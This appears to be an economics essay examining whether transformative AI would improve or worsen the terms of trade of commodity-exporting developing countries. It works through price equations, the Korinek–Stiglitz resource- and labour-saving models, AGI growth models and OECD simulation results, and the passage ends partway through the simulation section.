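# Would transformative AI worsen the terms of trade of commodity-exporting developing economies?

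## Terms of trade, commodity dependence and what decides a commodity price

Many developing countries earn most of their export income from primary commodities, which are goods exported with little processing, such as crops, fuels, metals and minerals. That income pays for imported machinery, medicines, electronics, software and often food. How much a given quantity of exports can buy depends on the terms of trade, which is the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. Economists have argued since the 1940s about the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis that primary commodity prices fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures. Large productivity gains from artificial intelligence (AI) in rich economies could improve commodity exporters' terms of trade by raising demand for copper and oil or by making the goods that rich economies sell cheaper. The same gains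 could worsen those terms by letting rich economies use less copper and oil.

### Measuring the terms of trade

When export prices rise by 10 per cent and import prices stay put, the terms of trade improve by 10 per cent and the same shipload of exports buys a tenth more. Chile is a convenient case because copper makes up about half of its goods exports. Between April 2020 and April 2021 the copper price went from $2.29 to $4.23 a pound, and Chile's terms of trade improved by around 30 per cent over roughly the same period, according to Brookings' *What is the terms of trade, and how is it calculated?*

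As a rule of thumb, a change in the terms of trade changes a country's real income by about the share of exports in gross domestic product (GDP) times the change in the terms of trade. If a country exports 30 per cent of its GDP and its terms of trade fall by 10 per cent, its exports pay for a tenth fewer imports, a loss of about 3 per cent of GDP. The rule assumes that trade is roughly in balance and that the country keeps buying and selling the same quantities. People do adjust, for instance by switching to local goods, so the true loss is usually a little smaller, unless the fall in export income also puts people out of work.

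The ordinary terms of trade mix commodity prices with the prices of everything else a country trades. The commodity terms of trade index covers only commodities, weighting their world prices by the country's own commodity exports and imports. Gruss and Kebhaj (2019), in *Commodity Terms of Trade*, built one at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 182 economies, using the prices of up to 45 commodities. Each commodity's weight is the country's net exports of it as a share of GDP, averaged over the previous three years. The change in the index is the sum of each commodity's percentage price change multiplied by its weight. So if a country has net oil exports worth 20 per cent of GDP and net wheat imports worth 5 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in the oil price lowers its index by 2 points, and a 10 per cent fall in the wheat price raises it by half a point. One point corresponds to income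 worth about 1 per cent of GDP, again assuming that quantities stay fixed.

The two measures are not interchangeable. Gruss and Kebhaj found that, over five-year spans, the median correlation between them was only about 0.5, and it was negative in about a quarter of economies.

A country's terms of trade can worsen even when its export prices rise, if its import prices rise by more. Rahman (2026), in *Changes in Commodity Terms of Trade Across Selected African Economies, January–May 2026*, used the IMF's commodity terms of trade index to compare the first two months of 2026 with the next three, a period in which the oil price rose from about $69 to $109 a barrel. The seven fuel exporters in the sample gained most. The index fell in 37 of the 51 economies, and in 22 of those 37 the prices of the country's commodity exports had risen, but by less than the prices of its commodity imports.

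### Which countries depend on commodities

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) classes an economy as commodity-dependent when commodities bring in more than 60 per cent of its merchandise export revenue. The threshold comes from a regression of human development on the commodity share of exports and other variables. The classification is slightly imprecise because, as UNCTAD notes, there is no universal definition of a primary commodity. In the latest count, for 2022–2024, 94 of 143 developing economies exceeded the threshold, as did about 80 per cent of the least developed countries, according to UNCTAD's *New dashboard helps countries chart a path beyond commodity dependence*.

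UNCTAD's *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025) counted 103 commodity-dependent countries in 2021–2023, of which 38 relied mainly on agriculture, 33 on energy and 32 on mining. Eight of the 103 were developed countries, such as Norway and Australia, which the United Nations' *World commodity trends and prospects* (2025) lists by product. That leaves about 35 developing countries that depended mainly on agriculture, 29 on energy and 31 on mining. An AI boom that raised metal prices and lowered crop prices would therefore help about as many of these developing countries as it hurt.

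Mining, fuel and farm exporters are also found in different regions. Africa has 20 of the mining-dependent countries, more than 60 per cent of the world total, and in Botswana mining products make up 91.5 per cent of merchandise exports. Fuel dependence is heaviest in Western and Central Asia and in Middle Africa, which includes Equatorial Guinea, where energy makes up 92.4 per cent of exports. Farm exporters are more scattered, across Eastern and Western Africa, South America and the islands of Oceania. All twelve South American countries depend on commodities, five mainly on agricultural products and the rest on fuels or minerals.

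Of the 106 countries that were commodity-dependent in 2012–2014, UNCTAD found that 99 still were a decade later. Indonesia left the group and South Africa joined it. The threshold applies to export values, so a price change alone can move a country across it.

The 60 per cent line also leaves out how much a country trades and what it imports. By the rule of thumb, an economy loses 1 per cent of GDP from a 10 per cent fall in its terms of trade if it exports 10 per cent of its GDP, and 5 per cent if it exports half, whatever it sells. In 2025 manufactures made up 75 per cent of Africa's merchandise imports and 19.5 per cent of its exports, according to UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026). A copper exporter that imports its wheat benefits from lower crop prices, and the United Nations reported that 46 of the 95 commodity-dependent developing countries in 2021–2023 were net importers of food,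 up from 37 two decades before.

### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI of any kind that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Before the industrial revolution the world economy grew by well under 1 per cent a year; in recent decades it has grown by about 3 per cent. A similar change could raise growth to 10 per cent a year, and world output would then double about every seven years instead of taking more than twenty.

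Most economic studies of AI assume far smaller gains than transformative AI would bring, typically a rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) of between a fraction of 1 per cent and several per cent over about a decade. Their results are useful for the next few years but cannot simply be scaled up, because a world that doubles its income every seven years may buy a different mix of goods, whereas a slightly richer world buys much the same mix as before. In the transformative case, the outcome for commodity exporters would depend largely on how much more copper or cocoa people wanted and how quickly new mines could open, which hardly matter in the modest case.

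### The price equation

A short formula puts these questions in order. Suppose that demand for a commodity grows each year by e·g − r − d·p per cent, and supply by s + u·p per cent. If the market clears every year, the two rates are equal, and solving for the price change p gives

p = (e·g − r − s) / (d + u)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **p** is the yearly percentage change in the commodity's price relative to other goods. If p is −2, the commodity loses 2 per cent a year against goods in general, even if inflation pushes its dollar price up.
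- **g** is the growth of world income, in per cent a year.
- **e** is the income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for the commodity when income rises by 1 per cent. It is low for staple foods, because people who already eat enough spend most of any extra income on other things. Economists call this regularity Engel's law.
- **r** is resource saving, the percentage by which new technology cuts demand each year at given prices. A motor that needs less copper adds to r, and so does software that tells a farmer where to leave out fertiliser. If new technology needs more of the commodity, as data centres need copper for their wiring, r can turn negative.
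- **s** is supply growth from better technology, again at given prices: higher-yielding seed, cheaper drilling, better guesses about where the ore lies. Depletion of good deposits counts against it.
- **d** is the response of demand to price, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent.
- **u** is the response of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. For crops it has two parts, more land under the plough and more from each hectare.

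The numerator is what the yearly gap between demand growth and supply growth would be at a constant price, and the denominator determines how far the price must move to close that gap.

In an illustrative transformative case, world income grows by 10 per cent a year (g = 10), the income elasticity is 0.6, resource saving is 2 per cent a year, better technology adds 5 per cent a year to supply, and the two price responses add up to 0.5. At a constant price, demand would grow by 6 − 2 = 4 per cent a year, one percentage point less than supply. Dividing this gap of −1 by 0.5 gives −2, so the price falls by 2 per cent a year. If technology instead adds 3 per cent a year to supply, the gap becomes +1 and the price rises by 2 per cent a year. After ten years, the commodity is about 18 per cent cheaper relative to other goods in the first case and about 22 per cent more expensive in the second,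 although the demand assumptions are the same in both.

Crop prices have shown this kind of sensitivity before. *Bursting the Bubble* (Baldos and Hertel, 2014) used a model of the world food system and found that farm productivity outpaced crop demand between 1961 and 2006, while prices trended downward. *Debunking the 'New Normal'* (Baldos and Hertel, 2016) assumed that productivity would grow only 60 per cent as fast in the years to 2050 and still projected falling prices, but warned that prices could rise if productivity growth slowed by more than that.

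The income elasticity matters more as growth speeds up. With d + u at 0.5, an error of 0.1 in e shifts the projected price change by 0.6 percentage points a year if the world economy grows at 3 per cent, and by 2 points if it grows at 10 per cent. In the second example above, an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would eliminate the price rise. Nobody has observed a world economy growing at 10 per cent, so the elasticity at that rate is a guess based on periods of slower growth. The elasticity also depends on who receives the extra income. An extra billion dollars would raise grain purchases much more if it went to poor households than if it went to shareholders in California.

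If nothing else in the formula changes, a higher g raises the price whenever e is above zero. But faster growth need not make commodities more expensive, because whatever speeds up growth in general may also speed up farming and mining. If s keeps pace with g and there is no resource saving, the numerator becomes (e − 1)·g. This is negative for any commodity with an income elasticity below 1, so faster growth makes its price fall faster. Baffes finds in *Analyzing Food Price Trends in the Context of Engel's Law* that higher income goes with lower real food prices, mainly through the price of manufactures, which the study uses to deflate food prices. Whether the same holds for AI depends on whether AI lowers the price of manufactures faster than the price of food.

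The denominator of the equation explains why the same news can move a price sharply at first but much less over ten years. Over a few months a mine cannot expand much and a car maker cannot redesign its wiring, so d and u are small; at d + u = 0.1, a gap of one point moves the price by 10 per cent. Over a decade, new mines open and engineers find substitutes, so both are larger. Battery metals adjusted faster. Prices of lithium, cobalt and nickel peaked in 2022, and in 2024 they fell by 28, 47 and 9 per cent respectively, which the United Nations attributed to increased production and slower growth in sales of electric-vehicle batteries. The formula is best read as describing trends over ten years or more.

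Even then, it describes a single competitive world market, with no cartels, export bans or government stockpiles. It also treats g, r and s as separate inputs, although one AI system might raise all three at once. With e at 0.6 and d + u at 0.5, a modest AI shock that adds 0.3 of a percentage point to world growth raises the price trend by under 0.4 of a point a year. Ordinary volatility would hide that, since the yearly change in Gruss and Kebhaj's index has a standard deviation of 6.7 per cent among commodity exporters.

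### When the terms of trade worsen and income grows

Exporters' income depends on the quantity they sell as well as the price, so it need not fall when the price does. Splitting the 0.5 in the example into d = 0.2 and u = 0.3 lets us calculate the volume of the commodity that the world buys. The last column of the table adds the yearly growth in price and volume to give the percentage growth in what all the exporters' sales can buy in other goods. World income grows by 10 per cent a year and the income elasticity is 0.6 throughout.

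| Case | Price | Volume | What the exports buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast supply growth (r = 2, s = 5) | −2 | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Slower supply growth (r = 2, s = 3) | +2 | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| Strong resource saving (r = 4, s = 3) | −2 | +2.4 | +0.4 |

The price falls at the same rate in the top and bottom rows, but exporters end up in quite different positions, which the terms of trade alone don't show. They sell much more when supply technology drives the price down. If buyers instead learn to do without the commodity, volume growth falls too, and the purchasing power of exports hardly changes.

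The first two rows also show that faster technical progress in exporters' own industry slows the growth of their export earnings, because demand responds so weakly to price that buyers get most of the gain. This happens whenever d is below 1. The new technology makes up for some of the lost revenue by freeing workers and machines for other jobs, but only for producers who have it. If a country's mines get none of it while the rest of the industry has s = 5, the country faces the same 2 per cent yearly price fall and its output shrinks by u·p, or 0.6 per cent, so its exports buy 2.6 per cent less every year. This is the case to worry about if AI's gains stay in rich economies, several of which mine and farm on a large scale themselves.

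For the economy as a whole, growth in real income is roughly growth in output plus the export share times the change in the terms of trade. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, exports are 30 per cent of GDP and the terms of trade fall by 2 per cent a year, real income still grows by 3.4 per cent. The rule of thumb measures only this gap of 0.6 percentage points between output growth and income growth.

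Statisticians measure output and real income separately. Real GDP counts volumes, so a country that pumps the same oil at half the price has the same real GDP but is poorer. Kehoe and Ruhl (2007) showed that in standard models a change in the terms of trade has no first-order effect on productivity when output is measured by real GDP, though it does change real income and consumption. Real gross domestic income captures the difference because it deflates a country's earnings by the prices of what those earnings buy (Reinsdorf 2009, *Terms of Trade Effects*). Evidence from past price changes fits this fairly well. Gruss and Kebhaj found that two years after an improvement in the commodity terms of trade worth 1 per cent of GDP, real GDP was on average about 0.1 per cent higher, consumption about 0.25 per cent higher and total domestic spending about 0.3 per cent higher. These averages cover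 ordinary ups and downs in prices, many of them temporary, and households may respond quite differently to a trend that lasts for decades.

World mining since the 1960s looks like the top row of the table over a longer period. Keller (2026), in *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations*, estimates that the price of mining exports rose by 500 per cent between 1962 and 2025, while prices in the world economy as a whole rose by 700 per cent and the volume of mining exports grew by 2,659 per cent. The relative price of mining exports therefore fell by a quarter, but the exports bought about twenty times as much in 2025 as in 1962. Keller takes this as a sign that exporters did relatively badly out of the trade, since technical progress is unlikely to explain most of the gap between volumes and prices. That can be true even though the exports bought far more. The total also includes Australia,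 which is not a developing economy, and producing the extra volume required labour and machinery and used up ore.

The terms of trade can also improve without a rise in export prices. If the price of coffee stays constant relative to goods in general, while AI cuts 3 per cent a year from the relative price of the machinery, medicines and software that a coffee exporter imports, the exporter's terms of trade improve by about 3 per cent a year. The p in the price equation measures the change in a commodity's price relative to goods in general, so the change in a country's terms of trade is p minus the change in the relative price of its imports. If p is −2 per cent a year and relative import prices fall by 3 per cent a year, the terms of trade improve by about 1 per cent a year even though the commodity's relative price falls.

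This channel works only for things the country buys from abroad, and only if sellers pass on their savings. A software firm with few rivals may leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit. Import baskets differ as much as export baskets do, which is one reason averages for "developing countries" are of little use here. According to UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026), the terms of trade of the least developed countries improved by 3.8 per cent in 2025 and those of African developing economies by 3 per cent, while those of developing economies as a whole worsened by 1 per cent.

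## Models of AI that saves resources and AI that saves labour

An invention that saves copper adds to resource saving (r) in the price equation, but it also makes the world slightly richer (g), which raises demand for copper again. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) use a model simple enough to solve by hand to work out which effect is larger. They expect AI to save both natural resources and labour, and so to devalue what many developing countries sell. But their model also includes a case in which AI makes resource exporters richer.

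### A model of resource-saving AI

One country owns N units of a natural resource and exports all of them. Advanced economies combine the resource with L units of skilled labour to make consumption goods, and they pay the exporter in those goods. World output is

Y = L^γ · N^(1−γ)

with γ between 0 and 1. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. In competitive markets it gives each input a fixed share of output, here γ for skilled labour and 1 − γ for the resource, however much of each there is. The exporter therefore earns (1−γ)·Y in total, or

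P = (1−γ) · Y/N

per unit of the resource. Consumption goods have a price of 1, so P is also the exporter's terms of trade.

AI enters the model as an innovation that raises γ by letting skilled workers do some of what the resource used to do, for example by routing lorries so that they burn less diesel. Producers can keep the old method, so they adopt the new one only if it yields more output. When γ rises by 0.01, output changes by about ln(L/N) per cent, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change is positive only if N is smaller than L, which is the model's definition of a scarce resource.

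The exporter gains because world output grows and any given share of it is worth more. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the productivity effect. The exporter also loses because the resource's share shrinks, which they call the displacement effect. For a rise in γ of 0.01, the export price changes by about

ln(L/N) − 1/(1−γ) per cent.

The term 1/(1−γ) is the displacement effect. It is large when the resource's share is small, since losing one percentage point out of 50 costs the exporter 2 per cent of its income and losing one out of 5 costs 20 per cent. The price falls whenever displacement outweighs productivity, which happens if

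N/L > exp(−1/(1−γ)).

This is the condition in the first proposition. With γ at 0.5, the exporter loses for any N/L between 0.135 and 1. Above 1, producers do not adopt the innovation. Below 0.135, the resource is so scarce that the extra output more than makes up for the smaller share.

Suppose that L = 1, N = 0.3 and γ rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

| | γ = 0.50 | γ = 0.55 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
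| World output | 0.548 | 0.582 | +6.2% |
| Export price (terms of trade) | 0.913 | 0.873 | −4.4% |
| Exporter's income | 0.274 | 0.262 | −4.4% |
| Skilled labour's income | 0.274 | 0.320 | +16.8% |

With N = 0.1 instead, output would rise by 12 per cent and the export price by 1 per cent.

In the table, skilled workers gain 0.046 and the exporter loses 0.012, so about a quarter of the gain would compensate the exporter. A government could arrange this with taxes inside one country, but transfers between countries are voluntary and limited, as Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*.

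The model is a special case of the price equation. Supply is fixed (s = u = 0), while demand rises one for one with income and falls one for one as the price rises (e = d = 1), so p = g − r. In the example, output grows by about 6 per cent and the innovation cuts demand at given prices and output by about 10 per cent, so the price falls by about 4 per cent. These values of e and d favour the exporter. With an income elasticity of 0.6, which is more plausible for a food crop, the price would fall by nearly 7 per cent. Buyers of most commodities also respond less than one for one to the price, so a given gap between demand and supply moves the price further.

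Few countries live off a resource alone. The second proposition covers those that have some skilled labour as well. Such a country loses if its own ratio of resources to skilled labour is higher than

n · (1 − γ·ln n) / (1 + (1−γ)·ln n)

where n is the world's ratio, N/L. In the example n is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.21, about four times the world's ratio, and a country at that point earns 80 per cent of its income from the resource. That would be extreme dependence, but the example also hands half of world income to resource owners. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put the real share below 5 per cent, counting crop land, pasture and timber as well as fuels and minerals. If the world share is 5 per cent, and the innovation again raises output by 1.2 per cent for each percentage point of income it takes from resources, the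 cut-off drops to about 11 per cent of national income, which an oil economy can easily exceed.

### How much depends on units and on the Cobb–Douglas form

The ratio of resources to skilled labour, N/L, depends on the units used to measure them. If a modeller measures the same resource in units a tenth of the size, a ratio of 0.3 becomes 3. The physical quantities are the same, but N/L is now above 1, so the innovation lowers output by 5 per cent and no producer wants it. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their adoption threshold of 1 holds only for the units they use. This is because their formula makes the old and new methods equally productive at exactly N/L = 1, which is an assumption about how good the new method is. Counting tonnes of copper and numbers of engineers therefore isn't enough to determine which side of the threshold the world is on.

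In percentage terms, the exporter loses if the innovation reduces the resource's share of world income by more than it raises world output. In the example, the share falls by 10 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.45, and output rises by 6 per cent, so the exporter loses. Both percentages can be measured after the innovation, at least in principle.

The Cobb–Douglas form also restricts the model by fixing the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily producers replace one input with another, at 1. Suppose that better engines make each barrel of oil go 10 per cent further. The oil price then rises a little, although one would expect it to fall. It rises because producers switch so readily towards the more effective input that they want as many barrels as before, and because the world is richer. In this model, an innovation can hurt the exporter only by changing γ itself.

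A more general function lets σ take other values. If the resource has a 5 per cent share of income and its supply is fixed, a 1 per cent gain in resource efficiency changes its price by 1 − 0.95/σ per cent, so the price falls whenever σ is below 0.95. At σ = 0.5 it falls by 0.9 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of all other inputs raises the price by 0.95/σ per cent, or 1.9 per cent at σ = 0.5. At that value, the exporter loses if AI improves resource efficiency more than about twice as fast as it improves the efficiency of labour and machines. At σ = 0.2, where substitution is harder, the exporter loses if resource efficiency improves more than about 1.3 times as fast.

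So the exporter's loss doesn't depend on the Cobb–Douglas form, although that form hides how much the loss depends on the relative speed of the two kinds of progress. The example also holds skilled labour constant at L = 1. If AI makes skilled workers more productive while it saves resources, the effective amount of L grows, and growth of about 9 per cent would cancel the 4.4 per cent price fall in the table. Transformative AI would presumably increase effective skilled labour by much more.

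### When AI replaces workers

The same paper also models labour-saving innovation. In the simplest version, rich countries combine capital K with labour-intensive goods L, such as textiles, from a developing country in a Cobb–Douglas function with capital's share α. Automation raises α, and the developing country loses if K/L is below exp(1/(1−α)), which mirrors the condition for the resource exporter. Alonso and co-authors have simulated a related mechanism numerically.

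Resource exporters appear when Korinek and Stiglitz add a third input. With ν for the resource's share, output is

Y = A · K^α · N^ν · L^(1−α−ν)

where L now stands for labour in general and A for total factor productivity. An innovation that replaces workers with machines raises α and takes the increase entirely out of labour's share. The resource keeps its share ν of a larger output, so its owners get the productivity effect and no displacement. Suppose that K/L is 3, ν is 0.05 and α rises from 0.35 to 0.40. Output and the resource price both rise by 5.6 per cent, and wages fall by 3.2 per cent. An oil exporter's terms of trade improve, while those of a country that lives by sewing shirts get worse.

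Over time, investors respond to the higher return on capital by building more machines, until the return falls back to what savers require. The additional machines raise output and the price of the resource further. Wages also recover if natural resources are plentiful. If resources are scarce enough, investors build so few additional machines that automation leaves workers worse off even in the long run.

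If machines can do everything that workers do, all the long-run gains from better technology go to resource owners. A worker then cannot earn more than the machine that could take over the job, and in the long run savers' patience and the wear on machines determine what a machine earns. Competition keeps the cost of a unit of output equal to its price, so when better technology reduces the inputs needed per unit, some input must become more expensive. Machines and workers cannot become more expensive in the long run, so the price of the resource rises.

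Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that are perfect substitutes for natural resources. The return on machines then sets the long-run price of the resource, and all the long-run gains go to workers. This case may be more relevant to oil exporters. Eden and Kuruc, in a model of the distant future, assume that fossil fuels have perfect but less productive substitutes. An abundant substitute limits the price of oil, and AI that made solar panels cheaper would lower that limit even while it raised demand for energy.

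### Land, energy and minerals in models of advanced AI

Economists who model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, have had to decide what remains scarce once labour isn't. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, separate what people can make more of from what they cannot. Chips, robots, factories and power plants count as capital. Land, space, minerals and solar radiation go into a fixed factor M. Chips may well be the bottleneck for some years, but factories can produce more of them, whereas nobody can produce more of the rare earth minerals inside them. Once machines have taken over enough tasks for labour to stop being scarce, output is

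Y = A · (K+L)^α · M^(1−α)

and each unit of M earns (1−α)·Y/M. If the fixed factor's share is 10 per cent, a doubling of machines and labour together raises its price by 87 per cent.

The fixed factor also limits growth. Without it, Korinek and Suh's simulated economy eventually grows 18 per cent a year after AGI. With it, as machines accumulate, each has less M to work with, so the return on machines falls until nobody wants to build more, and growth stops unless A keeps rising. The resource price would therefore climb steeply and then level off. In a simulation with a 10 per cent share for M and ordinary, gradual automation, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

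The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the Cobb–Douglas form keeps it constant. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects the share to change. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, and Trammell thinks this may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100 per cent if people eventually filled the planet with solar panels and robot factories. Resource-rich countries might still catch up somewhat in the meantime. American firms already build data centres in the Gulf states for the region's oil rather than its labour. But even if the poorest countries owned every natural resource, their share of world income would probably remain below 5 per cent for a long time, and foreigners own a good part of the resources in those countries.

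But the price of a resource can rise fast even if its owners receive a small share of income. If resource owners keep 5 per cent of an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year, and the quantity of the resource doesn't change, its price also rises by 10 per cent a year. Exporters would fall no further behind the world average, and their imports would grow along with everyone else's.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an AGI economy in which no fixed factor limits growth, because it assumes that computing power, or compute, can grow without limit. Output grows as fast as compute, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo sometimes treats compute as a bundle of computing and energy, in which case an energy exporter would be selling part of the input that earns nearly all income. But the model doesn't divide that income between computing and energy.

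Restrepo also shows that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI, but concedes that this proof fails if other finite resources are scarce. In that case, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce factors must still rise, but landowners could gain while workers lose, and the returns to any particular resource are not guaranteed to rise. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also lists the importance of natural resources among the things that determine whether wages rise or fall under full automation.

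Restrepo's main distinction, between bottleneck and supplementary work, also applies to commodities. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows or its value rises without limit. Cocoa is almost certainly supplementary, since an economy can grow indefinitely on a fixed cocoa harvest. Whether copper is a bottleneck depends on how far aluminium and better design can replace it. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would make both less likely to limit growth.

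Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, arrives at a different condition by starting from what consumers buy. People in this model spend on an automated good, on a good in fixed supply, such as land, and on everything else. They always divide what they don't spend on the automated good between the other two in the same proportion, so total spending on the fixed good is

p·S = (β/γ) · (M − q·X)

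Here p is the price of the fixed good and S its quantity, q·X is spending on the automated good, and M is the economy's supply of basic resources. β measures how much people value the fixed good, and γ (unrelated to the earlier γ) how much they value everything else. Automation lowers q. If q halves and people buy less than twice as much of the automated good, they have more left to bid for land, so the price of land rises. It falls if they buy more than twice as much. In Song's simulations, the price of land rises, stays constant or falls depending on how quickly people tire of additional automated goods.

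The formula is easy to check because it follows directly from the assumption about how people divide their spending, but the simulations use invented numbers. More importantly for commodity exporters, the automated good in this model uses none of the fixed good. That may be reasonable if the fixed good is a beach, but it is wrong for copper, because a boom in robots and data centres uses copper even when it absorbs money that people might have spent on other things.

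Song's extension to computing power is closer to the case of a mineral, because there the scarce item is an input. If better technology can make a fixed stock of computers produce ever more, and demand for their output stays the same, the income of the stock's owners falls towards zero. If the stock puts a hard cap on output, they keep earning. Physical scarcity alone therefore does not guarantee a metal exporter's income. The exporter is in the first case if engineers can use the metal ever more sparingly, and in the second if every device needs a fixed number of grams.

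### Cheaper goods from faster-growing economies

The terms of trade also depend on what rich economies charge for their own goods. In the model in *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002), each country uses capital to make its own set of products. A country that builds up capital faster than others produces more of the same products and has to cut their prices to sell them. Its trading partners then pay less for their imports and find more demand for their exports. In the model, even a small amount of trade is enough for this effect to make all countries grow at the same rate in the long run, so differences in saving or policy affect only how rich countries are relative to each other.

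A country's terms of trade in this model are

(μ / relative income)^(1/(ε−1))

where μ reflects how many products the country can make and ε is the price elasticity of foreign demand for them. With ε at 2.6, each percentage point by which a country outgrows the world costs it about 0.6 points of its terms of trade.

The figure of 2.6 comes from data on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. Across these countries, growth and the terms of trade show no correlation. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that this is because some countries grow by improving their technology or inventing products, which raises their export prices and masks the effect of accumulating capital. They therefore isolated the growth predicted by a low starting income, given a country's schooling and life expectancy. They reasoned that countries that start out poor for their level of schooling and health grow mainly by adding capital.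 One extra point of this growth was associated with a terms-of-trade loss of 0.6 points (standard error 0.27). Without the five oil exporters in the sample, the estimate is similar but less precise (standard error 0.35). Acemoglu and Ventura call the evidence preliminary.

These figures imply that if AI made rich economies grow 3 percentage points a year faster than commodity exporters, by producing more of the goods they already make, the relative price of those goods would fall by nearly 2 per cent a year. The terms of trade of an exporter that buys most of its imports from rich economies would improve at about the same rate. Prebisch and Singer expected the opposite, that rich economies would keep their productivity gains as higher incomes.

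AI may not produce that kind of growth. If it mainly lets rich economies sell new products, μ rises together with income and their export prices need not fall. AI suppliers with enough market power can also keep prices high even without new products. The model also assumes that ε is above 1, which excludes immiserising growth, where a country becomes poorer by producing more. Copper or coffee exporters as a group may face demand with an elasticity below 1. A single small exporter faces far more elastic demand, but its copper is the same as everyone else's, so its price depends on how much all the other mines produce.

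The transmission is also slow. With Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate of ε and exports of 30 per cent of GDP, a country closes about 1.1 per cent of the gap to its long-run relative income each year, so closing half of it takes about six decades. With world growth of 10 per cent in the same formula, closing half the gap still takes more than three decades.

### Two explanations for a flat resource share

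These models set out when exporters would gain or lose, but only data can show which of those conditions AI meets. The most relevant long series is the one behind Eden and Kuruc's figure of 5 per cent. The share of world income that goes to natural resources rises and falls with fuel prices but has had no trend for half a century. The world's population doubled over the same period.

One explanation is that the elasticity of substitution is close to 1, as in a Cobb–Douglas function. In that case, the price of a fixed resource rises in line with world output unless AI lets producers replace the resource itself. Korinek and Stiglitz's first proposition is then the right test.

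The other explanation is that substitution is difficult, and the share has stayed flat only because resource efficiency and new discoveries have happened to keep pace with the growth of labour and machines. AI could upset that balance in either direction. With σ = 0.5 and a resource in fixed supply, if AI makes labour and machines 2 per cent more effective each year and resource use 5 per cent more efficient, the price falls by 0.7 per cent a year. If labour and machines improve at the same rate but resource efficiency doesn't improve, the price rises by 3.8 per cent a year.

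Because the share has been flat, Eden and Kuruc conclude that it is unlikely to grow much. But they are studying human population, and their argument assumes that its long-run size won't be far outside historical experience, as it would be if billions of AI workers were counted.

Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that AI will on balance reduce demand for energy and natural resources, though data centres may raise it. They estimate neither effect. Over the next few years, a small saving could be enough to offset what resource exporters gain from faster growth. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. If the whole world gained that much, and demand for a resource rose in step with income, AI would need to cut use of the resource by only about half a per cent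 a year, at given prices and output, to cancel the gain to its exporters.

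## Calibrated simulations of AI in the world economy

Economists use numerical models of the world economy to estimate how large these effects might be. They calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce the production and trade recorded in some past year. Then they add AI and compute how prices, wages and trade change. Most published simulations estimate how far AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but some also contain information about crop and mineral prices.

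### How economists build a simulation

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Harvard University's Growth Lab, presents one of the most detailed models of AI in the world economy. The model starts from the OECD's input–output tables for 2019, which list what each industry bought from every other industry, at home and abroad, and what households bought. The tables cover 45 industries in 76 countries, plus one entry for the rest of the world. They include, for example, what Turkish car makers spent on Chinese metal, which gives a first estimate of how much cheaper a Turkish car becomes when Chinese metal does.

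Buyers react to new prices, so the model also needs elasticities of substitution. Filippucci and colleagues take theirs from earlier studies, some of which measured how trade responded to tariffs. Consumers have an elasticity of 1 between sectors, so they always spend the same share of their budget on food. Firms can hardly replace one material with another (an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.2), since a car maker cannot easily use plastic instead of steel. They can much more easily replace one country's copper with another's. The elasticity between the same product from different countries is above 1 in every industry, and higher for fuels and minerals than for cars.

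AI enters as a rise in total factor productivity over ten years, which the model calculates for each industry in each country:

productivity gain = 30% × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

The 30 per cent productivity gain on exposed tasks is the average of the three most precise estimates from studies of workers who used AI. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity increases by 6 per cent. If only a tenth are exposed, the increase is 1.2 per cent. The projected gains range from about 1 per cent in farming to over 10 per cent in finance and information technology.

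In the simulation, AI adoption follows the S-shaped curve of earlier technologies such as computers and the internet. By 2034, depending on the scenario, 30 to 60 per cent of firms in leading countries such as the United States and Korea use AI in their core business, compared with 2 to 10 per cent in Mexico and Colombia. The simulation then raises productivity in small steps, recalculating the wages and prices at which all markets clear after each one.

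### Crop prices and mineral prices

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the OECD country. After ten years, incomes are about 1 per cent higher than they would be without AI at the bottom of the range and 10 per cent higher at the top. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Among the large economies outside the OECD, Indonesia and South Africa gain least, at 0.05 to 0.25 points a year depending on the scenario.

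Differences in adoption explain more of these gaps than differences in what countries produce. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1. But Filippucci and colleagues estimate Latin America's adoption rates from national income, internet use, data centres and similar indicators. An OECD survey of employers found adoption in Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica closer to the US level, although the survey ran online and left out farming, which probably raised its figures.

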